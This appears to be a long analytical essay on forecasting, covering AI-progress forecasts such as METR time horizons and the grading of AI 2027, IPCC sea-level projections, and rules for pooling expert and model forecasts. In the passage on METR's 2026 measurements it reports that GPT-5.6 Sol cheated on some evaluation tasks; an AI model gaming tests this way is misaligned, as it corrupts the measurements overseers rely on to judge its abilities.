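Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. How much this difference matters depends on whether the four results in the table are independent. If they were, the superforecasters gave the combination a probability of about 3 in 100,000 and the experts about 2 in 1,000, so the record would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of large language models contributed to all four. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between two and four to one, which is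 only a modest reason to trust the experts more.

Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were also at least thirty times too high.

Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of judgment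 and models, though a trend line is a crude model. It was also a fairly weak test, because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

AI researchers also underestimated progress in mathematics. In the 2023 researcher survey, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI solved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. We can't tell from the 27-year median what chance the researchers gave to a solution in the first three years, but a constant yearly chance with that median would make it about 7%. The proof was therefore perhaps as surprising to them as the MMLU result was to the superforecasters.

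### What the time horizon measures

Many recent forecasts of AI concern METR's time horizon, or use it as an input. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead. It then has an AI attempt each task six times, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time t:

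log-odds of success = β × log(h / t)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI has a 50% chance of success, and β controls how quickly that chance drops as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the chance is 80%. tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about five and a half times the second, so the success rate used matters a great deal when comparing a forecast with a measurement.

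The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and AIs usually finish them much faster. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours, because the human times come from people who are new to the project and METR chose tasks that a computer can mark. METR found that AIs do substantially worse when someone judges the work as a whole.

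Outside analysts have found that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR tested stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

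Equal proportional increases in human time may not be equally hard for AIs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AIs. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line fitted to the whole history of horizons mixes the easy stretch with the hard ones.

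### How the trend held up

In March 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Applying that rate to GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 would have predicted about 4 hours for February 2026. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours. According to Cotra, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end was above the prediction.

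Time horizons kept growing roughly exponentially, but the growth sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, published after METR enlarged its task set in early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project cut the doubling time in its model from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

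Forecasts of faster progress were also wrong. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that AI might reach an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025, about three and a half times GPT-5's actual horizon.

Judgment did no better than the trend line on the same measure. By early March 2026, Cotra thought the January forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's set had 19 tasks that take people longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 had by then solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

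The expert panel's forecast was more cautious still. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth the experts expected by the end of the year had occurred within 18 days of the survey's opening.

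The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months from the survey's opening, the same as METR's original estimate. The four-month doubling time that already fitted the recent data would have given 6.4 hours. The experts also gave a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon at 80% reliability by 2030. Together, the two answers imply steady growth until December 2026 and then a doubling time of more than three years. Some respondents may have expected a sudden slowdown, or doubted that METR could still measure such long tasks, but they are at least as likely to have answered the two questions separately.

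#### The yardstick runs out

The measurements became less reliable just as the forecasts came due. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its 2026 task set, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR declined to give a firm figure for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

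The same month, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities, though it judged the model roughly on trend. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that the AIs remained weaker where the work needed judgment. METR staff did not find any of the evaluations that AIs designed for them useful.

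*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses scores on Epoch AI's capability index to estimate that the 80% horizon, which the panel forecast, was 26.7 hours on 1 September. If that estimate is right, the panel's year-end medians were too low by a factor of nearly eight, and AI reached the 8-hour mark about four years before the experts' median date.

Naam uses the 26.7-hour figure to argue the opposite, that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do. It is 133 times the 80% horizon that OpenAI reported for its staff's real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Part of this gap may come from impossible requests, which any measure of real work will include, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. Even so, the panel could have been badly wrong about the benchmark and less wrong about what the benchmark is supposed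 to indicate. Anyone who uses a benchmark miss to discount the panel's AGI dates needs an extra argument that the miss bears on those dates.

### The grading of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027, with enough numbers for others to check it. They considered this the single most likely course of events and 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Events could therefore happen later than in the scenario without contradicting their forecasts.

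In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) rated the pace of actual progress on each quantitative prediction relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
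| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Pace of growth in METR's 80% time horizon | 1 | 0.66 or 1.04 |

The time-horizon forecast has two scores because the group mistakenly published a graph that didn't match its model. AI progressed at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model, which the graph was meant to show. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread had already cited GPT-5's 25-minute time horizon as strong evidence against the model, because the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The objection was sound, but it applied to the graph rather than the model.

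Overall progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at roughly 70–90%. But they had also dropped some older predictions from the evaluation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which would cover the SWE-bench miss, so the improvement may not all come from new evidence. They were grading their own forecasts, though they were candid about failures and called their prediction about AI's prominence in public opinion their biggest error. China had also not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

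In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right about the speed-up at Anthropic, AI is accelerating AI research five months ahead of the scenario. With Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, that lead would shrink or disappear. In February, the closely related estimate of how much AI helps software research had been behind the scenario, mainly because the graders had lowered their estimate of its starting value. Both grades depended on inputs that are very hard to measure.

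Hardly anyone had forecast the METR result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland and colleagues' model had put the result in the far tail, so both people and models underestimated the acceleration.

### The older compute models

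Cotra's biological anchors and the other models that Epoch AI reviewed gave transformative AI by 2030 a probability of between 1% and 8%, so nobody can score them directly before then. Their inputs are easier to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, though they were very unsure, was that no leading company had carried out a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If they were right, the rapid improvement in AI abilities over that year fits poorly with a model that treats training computation as the main driver, and better with one that gives plenty of weight to better algorithms.

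The low probabilities that the 2022 compute models gave to early transformative AI look worse now than they did then, but this judgment rests on intermediate evidence. If no transformative AI exists at the end of 2030, an 8% forecast will have been reasonable.

### Sea level: a good total with a bad part

The IPCC's 1995 report came out soon after satellites began measuring global sea level, so its projections can be checked against thirty years of satellite data. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*. The mid-range projection was a rise of nearly 8 cm over the thirty years, and the sea rose about 9 cm. The projection of the total rise was remarkably good, given how simple the models of the time were.

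The 1995 projection was much less accurate for the ice sheets. It underestimated their contribution by more than 2 cm, mostly because it missed the faster flow of ice into the ocean. The total was only about 1 cm too low, so the projections for the other contributions must together have been at least 1 cm too high, offsetting part of the ice-sheet error.

How accurate the projections look depends on which report is checked. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that the sea had risen 3.2 mm a year since 1993, compared with a best estimate of 2 mm a year in the IPCC's later projections. The newer models were less accurate on total sea-level rise than the older ones.

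For someone worried about the upper tail, the accuracy of the ice-sheet projection matters more than the accuracy of the total. The ice sheets contributed little over these thirty years, so a 2 cm error in their contribution was easy to miss in the total. By 2100 they could contribute more than a metre, and the other components cannot offset an error on that scale. An assessor in 2025 who trusted the models' upper tail because the 1995 projection of the total was accurate would be relying on the component the models got most wrong.

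### From the centre to the tail

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. Skill may still matter for forecasting long-run risk, but accuracy on 38 mostly short-range questions doesn't show whose tail estimates are right.

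When a tail event does happen, the arithmetic is more informative than it is for a string of non-events, but it still depends on the alternative. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident in a model, the model gives some event 4%, and the event happens. If the assessor thinks the event would have had a 30% chance had the model been badly wrong, confidence in the model falls to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 35%.

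If the chance under the alternative was only 8%, confidence in the model falls to 67%. In both cases, the surprise shifts some trust to whichever rival predicted the event better, but it doesn't refute the model. If no rival predicted it better, there is no reason to shift trust. Doubts about the measurement, like those about METR's speed-up, weaken the effect further.

Judging forecasters by surprises chosen after the fact also distorts their record. Anyone who gives 5% to enough unrelated events will eventually see one happen, and critics will remember that one. A fair test counts every 5% forecast the person made, and it needs many of them.

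### Taleb's objection to tournaments

The statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb has a different objection to tournaments, arguing that even a perfect record on yes/no questions would give no information about the risks that matter. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, and two colleagues replied in 2022 that this was a false dichotomy, because tournament probabilities can still help to flag tail risk. Taleb, Richman and colleagues responded with a mathematical argument in *The Probability Conflation* (2023).

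Let X be the size of a loss and K a threshold. A tournament question asks for P_K, the probability that X exceeds K. A decision-maker needs G_K, the expected loss from everything beyond the threshold. The two are related by

G_K = K × P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term is the probability times the loss at the threshold, and the integral adds the expected loss in excess of the threshold. If P_x in the tail is proportional to x^(−α), with α above 1, the formula reduces to G_K = K × P_K × α/(α − 1). The expected loss is then 1.5 times K × P_K if α is 3, and 6 times if α is 1.2. Two hazards with the same 5% chance of passing the threshold can therefore differ fourfold in expected loss, and even a perfect forecast of that 5% would not distinguish them. When α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for pandemics,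 and say that the same applies to wars.

Small errors in probability can also produce large errors in the estimated size of a loss. With α at 0.5, a loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded is four times as large as one with a 2% chance, yet forecasts of 1% and 2% get nearly the same tournament score.

Taleb is right that a good score on yes/no questions does not validate anyone's view of how bad an extreme outcome would be. But the formula also partly supports Tetlock, because the integral consists entirely of yes/no probabilities at higher and higher thresholds. A forecaster who answered all of those questions well would have described the whole tail. In practice, though, events beyond the higher thresholds almost never happen, so nobody can score the answers.

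Taleb's objection applies more strongly to forecasts of sea-level rise than to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Damage from sea-level rise keeps growing past any threshold, so a 5% chance of exceeding two metres is an incomplete forecast, although losses cannot be infinite because the world's ice is finite. Whether advanced AI arrives by 2030 is a yes/no question, and a government deciding whether to prepare by then needs exactly that probability. The arrival date also has no long tail on the early side, because it cannot be earlier than today. The objection does apply fully to forecasts of how much harm an early arrival would do.

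## What does each way of averaging forecasts do to the tails?

When the evidence does not settle whose tail is right, an assessor may average the forecasts, which statisticians call pooling. The choice of averaging rule can change the resulting probability of an extreme outcome more than a thousandfold. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, reviewed decades of work on pooling and found no rule that everyone accepts or that works best in every case.

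### Three rules and one example

In an invented example, a model's forecast of sea-level rise by 2100 is a bell curve with a mean of 0.7 m and a standard deviation of 0.15 m, while an expert panel's forecast is a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A rise of 1.5 m is 5.3 standard deviations above the model's mean, so the model gives about a one in 20 million chance of exceeding it. The same rise is only one standard deviation above the experts' mean, so they give a 15.9% chance.

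In the formulas below, w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two sources and add up to 1. The linear pool averages the probabilities. For every value x,

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x).

Quantile averaging works on the values instead. If Q(p) is the value at percentile p, then

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p).

On a graph of the two cumulative curves, the linear pool averages them vertically and quantile averaging does so horizontally. The geometric pool multiplies the densities (the heights of the bell curves), each raised to the power of its weight:

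f(x) = f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ / C,

where the constant C makes the total probability 1. For a single yes/no event, the assessor does the same with the odds, O = O₁^w₁ × O₂^w₂. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out, this is an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds.

With equal weights, the three rules give these results.

| | Mean (m) | Standard deviation (m) | 95th percentile (m) | Chance of more than 1.5 m |
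|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.000005% |
| Experts | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 15.9% |
| Linear pool | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.64 | 7.9% |
| Quantile averaging | 0.85 | 0.33 | 1.38 | 2.3% |
| Geometric pool | 0.72 | 0.20 | 1.06 | 0.007% |

Using the linear pool is like tossing a coin to choose a source and then drawing from that source's curve. Its mean is the average of the two means. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average of the two variances, 0.136, plus the variance between the two means, 0.0225. The model's probability of exceeding 1.5 m is almost zero, so the pool's probability is about half of the experts' 15.9%.

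Quantile averaging has the same mean but leaves out the variance between the sources. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, explain that averaging two bell curves this way gives a third, whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs, here 0.85 m and 0.325 m. A rise of 1.5 m is then two standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of exceeding it is 2.3%. As a check, the 97.7th percentile is 1.0 m for the model and 2.0 m for the experts, and the midpoint is 1.5 m.

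The geometric pool of two bell curves is also a bell curve, but the arithmetic uses precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The model's precision is 44.4 and the experts' is 4. The pool's precision is their average, 24.2, for a standard deviation of 0.20. Its mean weights each source by its precision:

(44.4 × 0.7 + 4 × 1.0) / 48.4 = 0.72.

The weights are equal, but the model has eleven times as much influence on the mean because its curve is narrow. A rise of 1.5 m is 3.8 standard deviations above the pooled mean, so the geometric pool gives it a probability of 0.007%. Pooling the odds of this one event instead gives about 0.01%, so the geometric result also depends on whether one pools whole curves or single events. The linear pool gives 7.9% either way.

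### A tail that only one source contains

Under the linear pool, an event's probability is always at least each source's probability multiplied by its weight. If experts have half the weight and give 15.9%, the pooled probability is at least 7.9%, whatever the model's probability is. The geometric pool has no such minimum. The next table shows pooled probabilities for the single event "more than 1.5 m", varying only the model's probability.

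| Model's probability | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.01% | 7.9% | 0.43% |
| 0.0001% | 7.9% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 7.9% | 0 |

Each hundredfold cut in the model's probability lowers the geometric average about tenfold, and a zero from either source makes the average zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* counts this sensitivity to low probabilities as an advantage, which it is when the low probability comes from knowledge. If one colleague gives a 0.01% chance that a meeting will take place because she has read the cancellation notice, the others' 50% should count for very little.

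But an ice-sheet model may give a tiny probability only because its builders left a process out, and in a geometric pool that omission lowers the combined forecast as much as strong evidence against the outcome would. Nobody can tell from data whether such a model should give 0.01% or 0.0001%, since the answer depends on the shape the modeller assumed for the far tail. The same goes for a compute-based model that gives advanced AI almost no chance of arriving within two years because it leaves out AI's contribution to AI research.

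*Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of a US project that combined Covid-19 models, shows how easily forecasts can end up assigning zero probability to some outcomes. The teams submitted percentiles from the 1st to the 99th, and the evaluators assumed that each team gave no probability to anything outside that range. This assumption moves at most 1% of each model's probability at each end in a linear pool, but in a geometric pool it would have ruled out every outcome that fell outside even one model's range.

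Quantile averaging doesn't guarantee that one source's tail risk carries through to the average, as linear averaging does, or let one source rule out an outcome by giving it zero probability, as geometric averaging does. But it can put most of the probability where every source puts very little. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the variance of the quantile average is never larger than the average variance of the sources and does not depend on how far apart their centres are. Suppose that one ice-sheet model without collapsing cliffs gives a mean sea-level rise of 0.7 m, another with them gives 1.7 m, and both forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.15 m. The quantile average is a normal distribution with a mean of 1.2 m and the same standard deviation. It gives a 68% chance of a rise between 1.05 and 1.35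 m, a range to which each model gives about 1%.

According to Howerton and colleagues, each rule implies a different explanation for the disagreement. The linear pool treats the sources as alternative accounts of what will happen and keeps their differences. Quantile averaging treats them as noisy estimates of one underlying distribution and averages the differences out. The alternative-accounts explanation fits better if experts and models disagree about whether a process such as cliff collapse will happen at all. The noise explanation fits a dozen specialists who share much the same picture but write down slightly different percentiles.

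Some forecasting groups also trim a pool by dropping the highest and lowest probabilities at each value before averaging the rest. Howerton and colleagues describe this as a remedy for pools that are too wide. It is a poor choice when only a minority source includes the danger. The IPCC's four projections gave chances between 2% and 51% for more than a metre of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, and trimming would discard both the 2% and the 51%.

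### The same rules with AI forecasts

The tournament's superforecasters gave transformative AI by 2070 a 3.75% chance when asked directly, but their own inputs implied 53%. The linear pool, which averages the two probabilities, is 28%. The geometric pool is 17%, because the odds are 0.039 and 1.13 and their geometric mean is 0.21. Quantile averaging does not apply, because a yes/no forecast has no percentiles to average.

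One argument for the geometric figure is that updating each forecast on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes. Suppose something happens that is four times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2070 as if it won't. The geometric pool rises from 17% to 46% in either order. The linear pool rises from 28% to 48% if the assessor updates first, and to 61% if the assessor pools first.

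This flaw in the linear pool goes away if the assessor also updates the weights. The event was more likely under the 53% forecast than under the 3.75% one, so the weight on the 53% forecast should rise from one half to 70%. The linear pool then gives 61% in either order. An assessor who uses a linear pool therefore has to treat the weights as beliefs about which source is right and revise them as evidence comes in.

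Epoch AI used both rules in its 2023 review. It pooled the five model-based forecasts linearly, reasoning that each model gives the chance of transformative AI if its assumptions hold, so the overall chance is the sum of these, each multiplied by the chance that the model's assumptions do hold. It used the geometric mean of odds for the judgment-based forecasts because these were already overall views. The argument for linear pooling works only if exactly one model has the right assumptions. That is doubtful, since someone might emulate a human brain in a world where Cotra's anchors are also correct.

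Both rules are easy to apply to the model-based figures in Epoch AI's table, using its average weights.

| Chance of transformative AI by | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| 2050 | 29% | 24% |
| 2100 | 51% | 51% |

The 2050 figures differ by only five points. The models' probabilities for that year range from 8% to 47%, and in that range averaging odds and averaging probabilities give similar answers. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) has a similar example of three hurricane models with landfall probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. Averaging the probabilities gives 35%, and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 31%. The choice of rule matters most when the sources differ by factors of a hundred or more.

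The weights matter far more for 2050. Epoch AI published the weights that each of eight staff members chose, and their trust in the biological anchors model ranged from 14% to 83%. The linear pool for 2050 is 16% with the weights of the staff member who trusted that model least, and 41% with the weights of the one who trusted it most.

Epoch AI's warning that the averaging method mattered even more than the weights makes more sense when dates are averaged. Its linear pool reached 10% in 2032 and 50% in 2089. Averaging the models' 10% dates with the same weights gives 2038, six years later, which makes the early tail thinner. The averaged median falls after 2101. The model that counts discoveries has only 3% of the weight, but its median lies beyond the year 3000, which makes the average at least 27 years later than it would be if that model's median were 2100.

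Quantile averaging fails if a source allows that advanced AI may never arrive. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of "never", the percentiles above the 80th are infinite or undefined, and so is the average at those percentiles, however small that forecaster's weight is. In the late tail, the averaged forecast therefore gives "never" the same probability as the most sceptical source does.

### Was the ice-sheet experts' 95th percentile 84 cm or 53 cm?

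The first elicitation of ice-sheet specialists, in 2012, gave a 95th percentile of 84 cm for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100. De Vries and van de Wal (2015) reworked the same answers in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* and got 53 cm.

De Vries and van de Wal first showed how much the original figure depended on choices the experts had not made. The thirteen experts had given a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for how fast each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100. To get a total, the organisers fitted a lopsided curve to each ice sheet, assumed correlations between them, and assumed that the rate would rise in a straight line through the century. The fitted curve needs a lowest possible value, which nobody had asked the experts for. Choosing it so that the curve passed exactly through the three pooled percentiles raised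 the 95th percentile of the total to 117 cm. Setting it at −3 mm a year for every ice sheet lowered that percentile to 70 cm, so the choice of lowest value changed the upper tail by almost half a metre.

De Vries and van de Wal also objected to the pooling. The weighted experts' median for West Antarctica was 1.6 mm a year and their 95th percentile was 16.9, close to the highest individual answers. They attributed this to a few experts who gave very high estimates and had also received high weights. They thought the result should show the lack of consensus about the upper end.

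They therefore gave everyone equal weight and built a "consensus distribution". For each ice sheet and each of the three percentiles, they fitted a curve to the spread of the experts' answers. They then drew a low, a middle and a high value for each ice sheet from these curves, fitted a distribution through the three, and combined the ice sheets. They repeated this 10,000 times and reported the middle result for each percentile of the total. The 95th percentile came out at 53 cm, with half of the results between 38 and 77 cm. The median rose slightly, from 29 to 35 cm, so the change was almost entirely in the upper tail.

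Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, replied that the consensus distribution was an unorthodox form of quantile averaging. They showed that the density of a quantile average is the harmonic mean of the sources' densities at matching percentiles:

f(Q(p)) = 2 / (1/f₁(Q₁(p)) + 1/f₂(Q₂(p))).

The harmonic mean leans heavily towards the smaller number. For 0.01 and 0.99 it is 0.0198, while the ordinary average is 0.5. So if one expert gives a region a low density, the combined forecast also has a low density there, regardless of what the other experts think.

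The formula is correct, but it does not give the narrow source a veto, because the two densities belong to different values. In the worked example, the 97.7th percentile is at 1.0 m for the model, where its density is 0.36, and at 2.0 m for the experts, where theirs is 0.11. The harmonic mean is 0.17, closer to the experts' figure. A low density at a given percentile usually indicates a wide curve, so the harmonic mean is usually closer to the wider source's density. Quantile averages are narrow mainly because they ignore the distance between the sources' centres.

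The match with de Vries and van de Wal's procedure is also only approximate. Bamber and colleagues assumed a least-squares fit that returns the average of the experts' answers, whereas de Vries and van de Wal fitted the whole spread of answers and reported the median. A few very high answers raise an average more than a median, so 53 cm is probably below what true quantile averaging would give.

The stronger part of the reply is that pooled forecasts can be tested, because formal elicitations often include questions from the experts' field whose answers the organisers know. Researchers can then check how often the truth falls outside a pooled range. In 18 of 33 such studies, quantile averaging fitted the known answers so badly that a standard statistical test would reject it at the 5% level, and in nine the test would reject it at the 0.1% level. Cooke's later paper extended the comparison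 to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. The test rejected quantile averaging in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in only two. Cooke invented the scoring method behind these comparisons, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

The evidence against quantile averaging is weaker in the two ice-sheet elicitations in Cooke's table. Quantile averaging passes the 5% test in both, with probabilities of 8% for 2012 and 9% for 2018, while the equally weighted linear pool scored 49% and 13%. The test therefore gives good reason to prefer the linear pool in the 2012 study but hardly any in the 2018 study. The studies had only 11 and 16 test questions, so neither result is much evidence about the true upper tail.

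Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) made the best-known case for averaging quantiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They proved that the quantile average always has the same mean as the probability average and is always narrower. They also compared the two on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation, and the quantile average did better both when the probability average was too confident and when it was not confident enough.

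The two sets of tests probably disagree because the forecasters differ. Professional economists use much the same data and their curves overlap heavily, so differences between their centres may be mostly noise. In many of Cooke's studies, the experts' ranges do not overlap at all, so some of the experts must be wrong. The gap between ice-sheet models and ice-sheet experts is more like the gaps in Cooke's studies.

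Cooke also says that quantile averaging is right for interpolation. If experts have estimated how widely a pollutant spreads 10 km and 20 km downwind, averaging the percentiles for the two distances gives a sensible range for 15 km, whereas a linear pool of the two could be wider than the range for 20 km. By the same logic, averaging the 2018 ice-sheet percentiles for the 2 °C and 5 °C paths is a reasonable way to get a rough estimate for 3.5 °C.

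### Evidence counted twice

Every rule so far takes the sources' curves as given, so none of them corrects for judges who have already relied on the model.

Suppose a panellist would give transformative AI by some date a 3% chance without looking at any model. A model gives 53%. The panellist reads it, gives it a third of the weight, and reports

2/3 × 3% + 1/3 × 53% = 19.7%.

An assessor who knows nothing of this averages 19.7% with the model's 53% and gets 36%. The assessor meant to give the model half the weight, but it has two thirds. If the panellist gives the model a share λ and the assessor gives the panellist a weight w, the model's real weight is

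(1 − w) + wλ.

The panellist's 19.7% was already a pool of judgment and model. An assessor who thinks the model should get a weight of one third should use the 19.7% unchanged. One who prefers a half needs to know λ to adjust it, but surveys rarely ask for λ, which probably varies a great deal between respondents.

Double counting moves the tail towards whatever the shared source contains. For sea level, it makes the upper tail too thin if the experts have already taken cautious models into account. For AI in 2026, it makes early arrival look too likely, because the best-known extrapolations have the fatter early tail. METR's study of Anthropic, for instance, affected both Mowshowitz's probability and Lifland and colleagues' filtered model, so averaging those two forecasts counts the study twice.

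Experts also share evidence with one another. If n forecasts have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair has a correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the correlation between experts' errors is ρ = 0.5, twenty experts provide about as much information as two independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit et al., 2019) lists correlated experts among the field's unsolved problems.

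Whether averaging is right also depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 10%, study a question separately and both arrive at 30%. If they read the same report, the combined forecast should be 30%. If they found independent pieces of evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by 3.9, and the two together multiply them by 14.9. That raises the probability to 62%, above any average of the two forecasts. Koliander and colleagues describe the ideal pool as the forecast of someone who had seen all the data. To compute it, an assessor needs to know the sources' starting points and how much their evidence overlaps, as well as their final distributions.

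### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

An average of forecasters' probabilities tends to be too cautious because the forecasters usually have some independent evidence, so many researchers correct it by moving it away from 50%. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) applies this correction to forecasts that 2,365 people made on 166 yes/no questions about world affairs between 2011 and 2013. The method combines the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor estimated from questions whose answers are known. The paper reports that the combined probabilities were sharp and well calibrated, including on questions not used to estimate the factor.

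The correction has a drastic effect on tails. Doubling the log-odds, which squares the odds, turns 5% into 0.3%. It can even move a forecast the wrong way. In the example of two forecasters who reach 30% from a 10% base rate, doubling lowers their average to 16%, whereas the correct answer with independent evidence is 62%. The evidence had raised both forecasts, but the correction lowers them because it pushes away from 50%. Forecasts of early AI arrival are often in this position, since many people have raised their estimates from a low starting point but not yet past 50%. An assessor could push away from a base rate instead, but would have to choose one, and the outside views of AI in Epoch AI's review show how much that choice can vary.

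### What tests on resolved forecasts show about the tails

The choice of rule seems to make only a modest difference away from the tails. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that the geometric pool has typically done better than the linear pool on real data. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the methods it compared performed about equally well, and that most beat the plain average and the median. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the linear pool ranked in the better half of forecasters on 36 of 44 questions.

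Differences in a tail hardly affect the usual scores on yes/no questions. Satopää and colleagues' forecasters competed on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). When an event does not happen, a 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and a 1% forecast scores 0.0001. A rule that wrongly shrinks every 5% to 1% will therefore look slightly better until one of the events happens, which may be very rare in a set of 166 questions.

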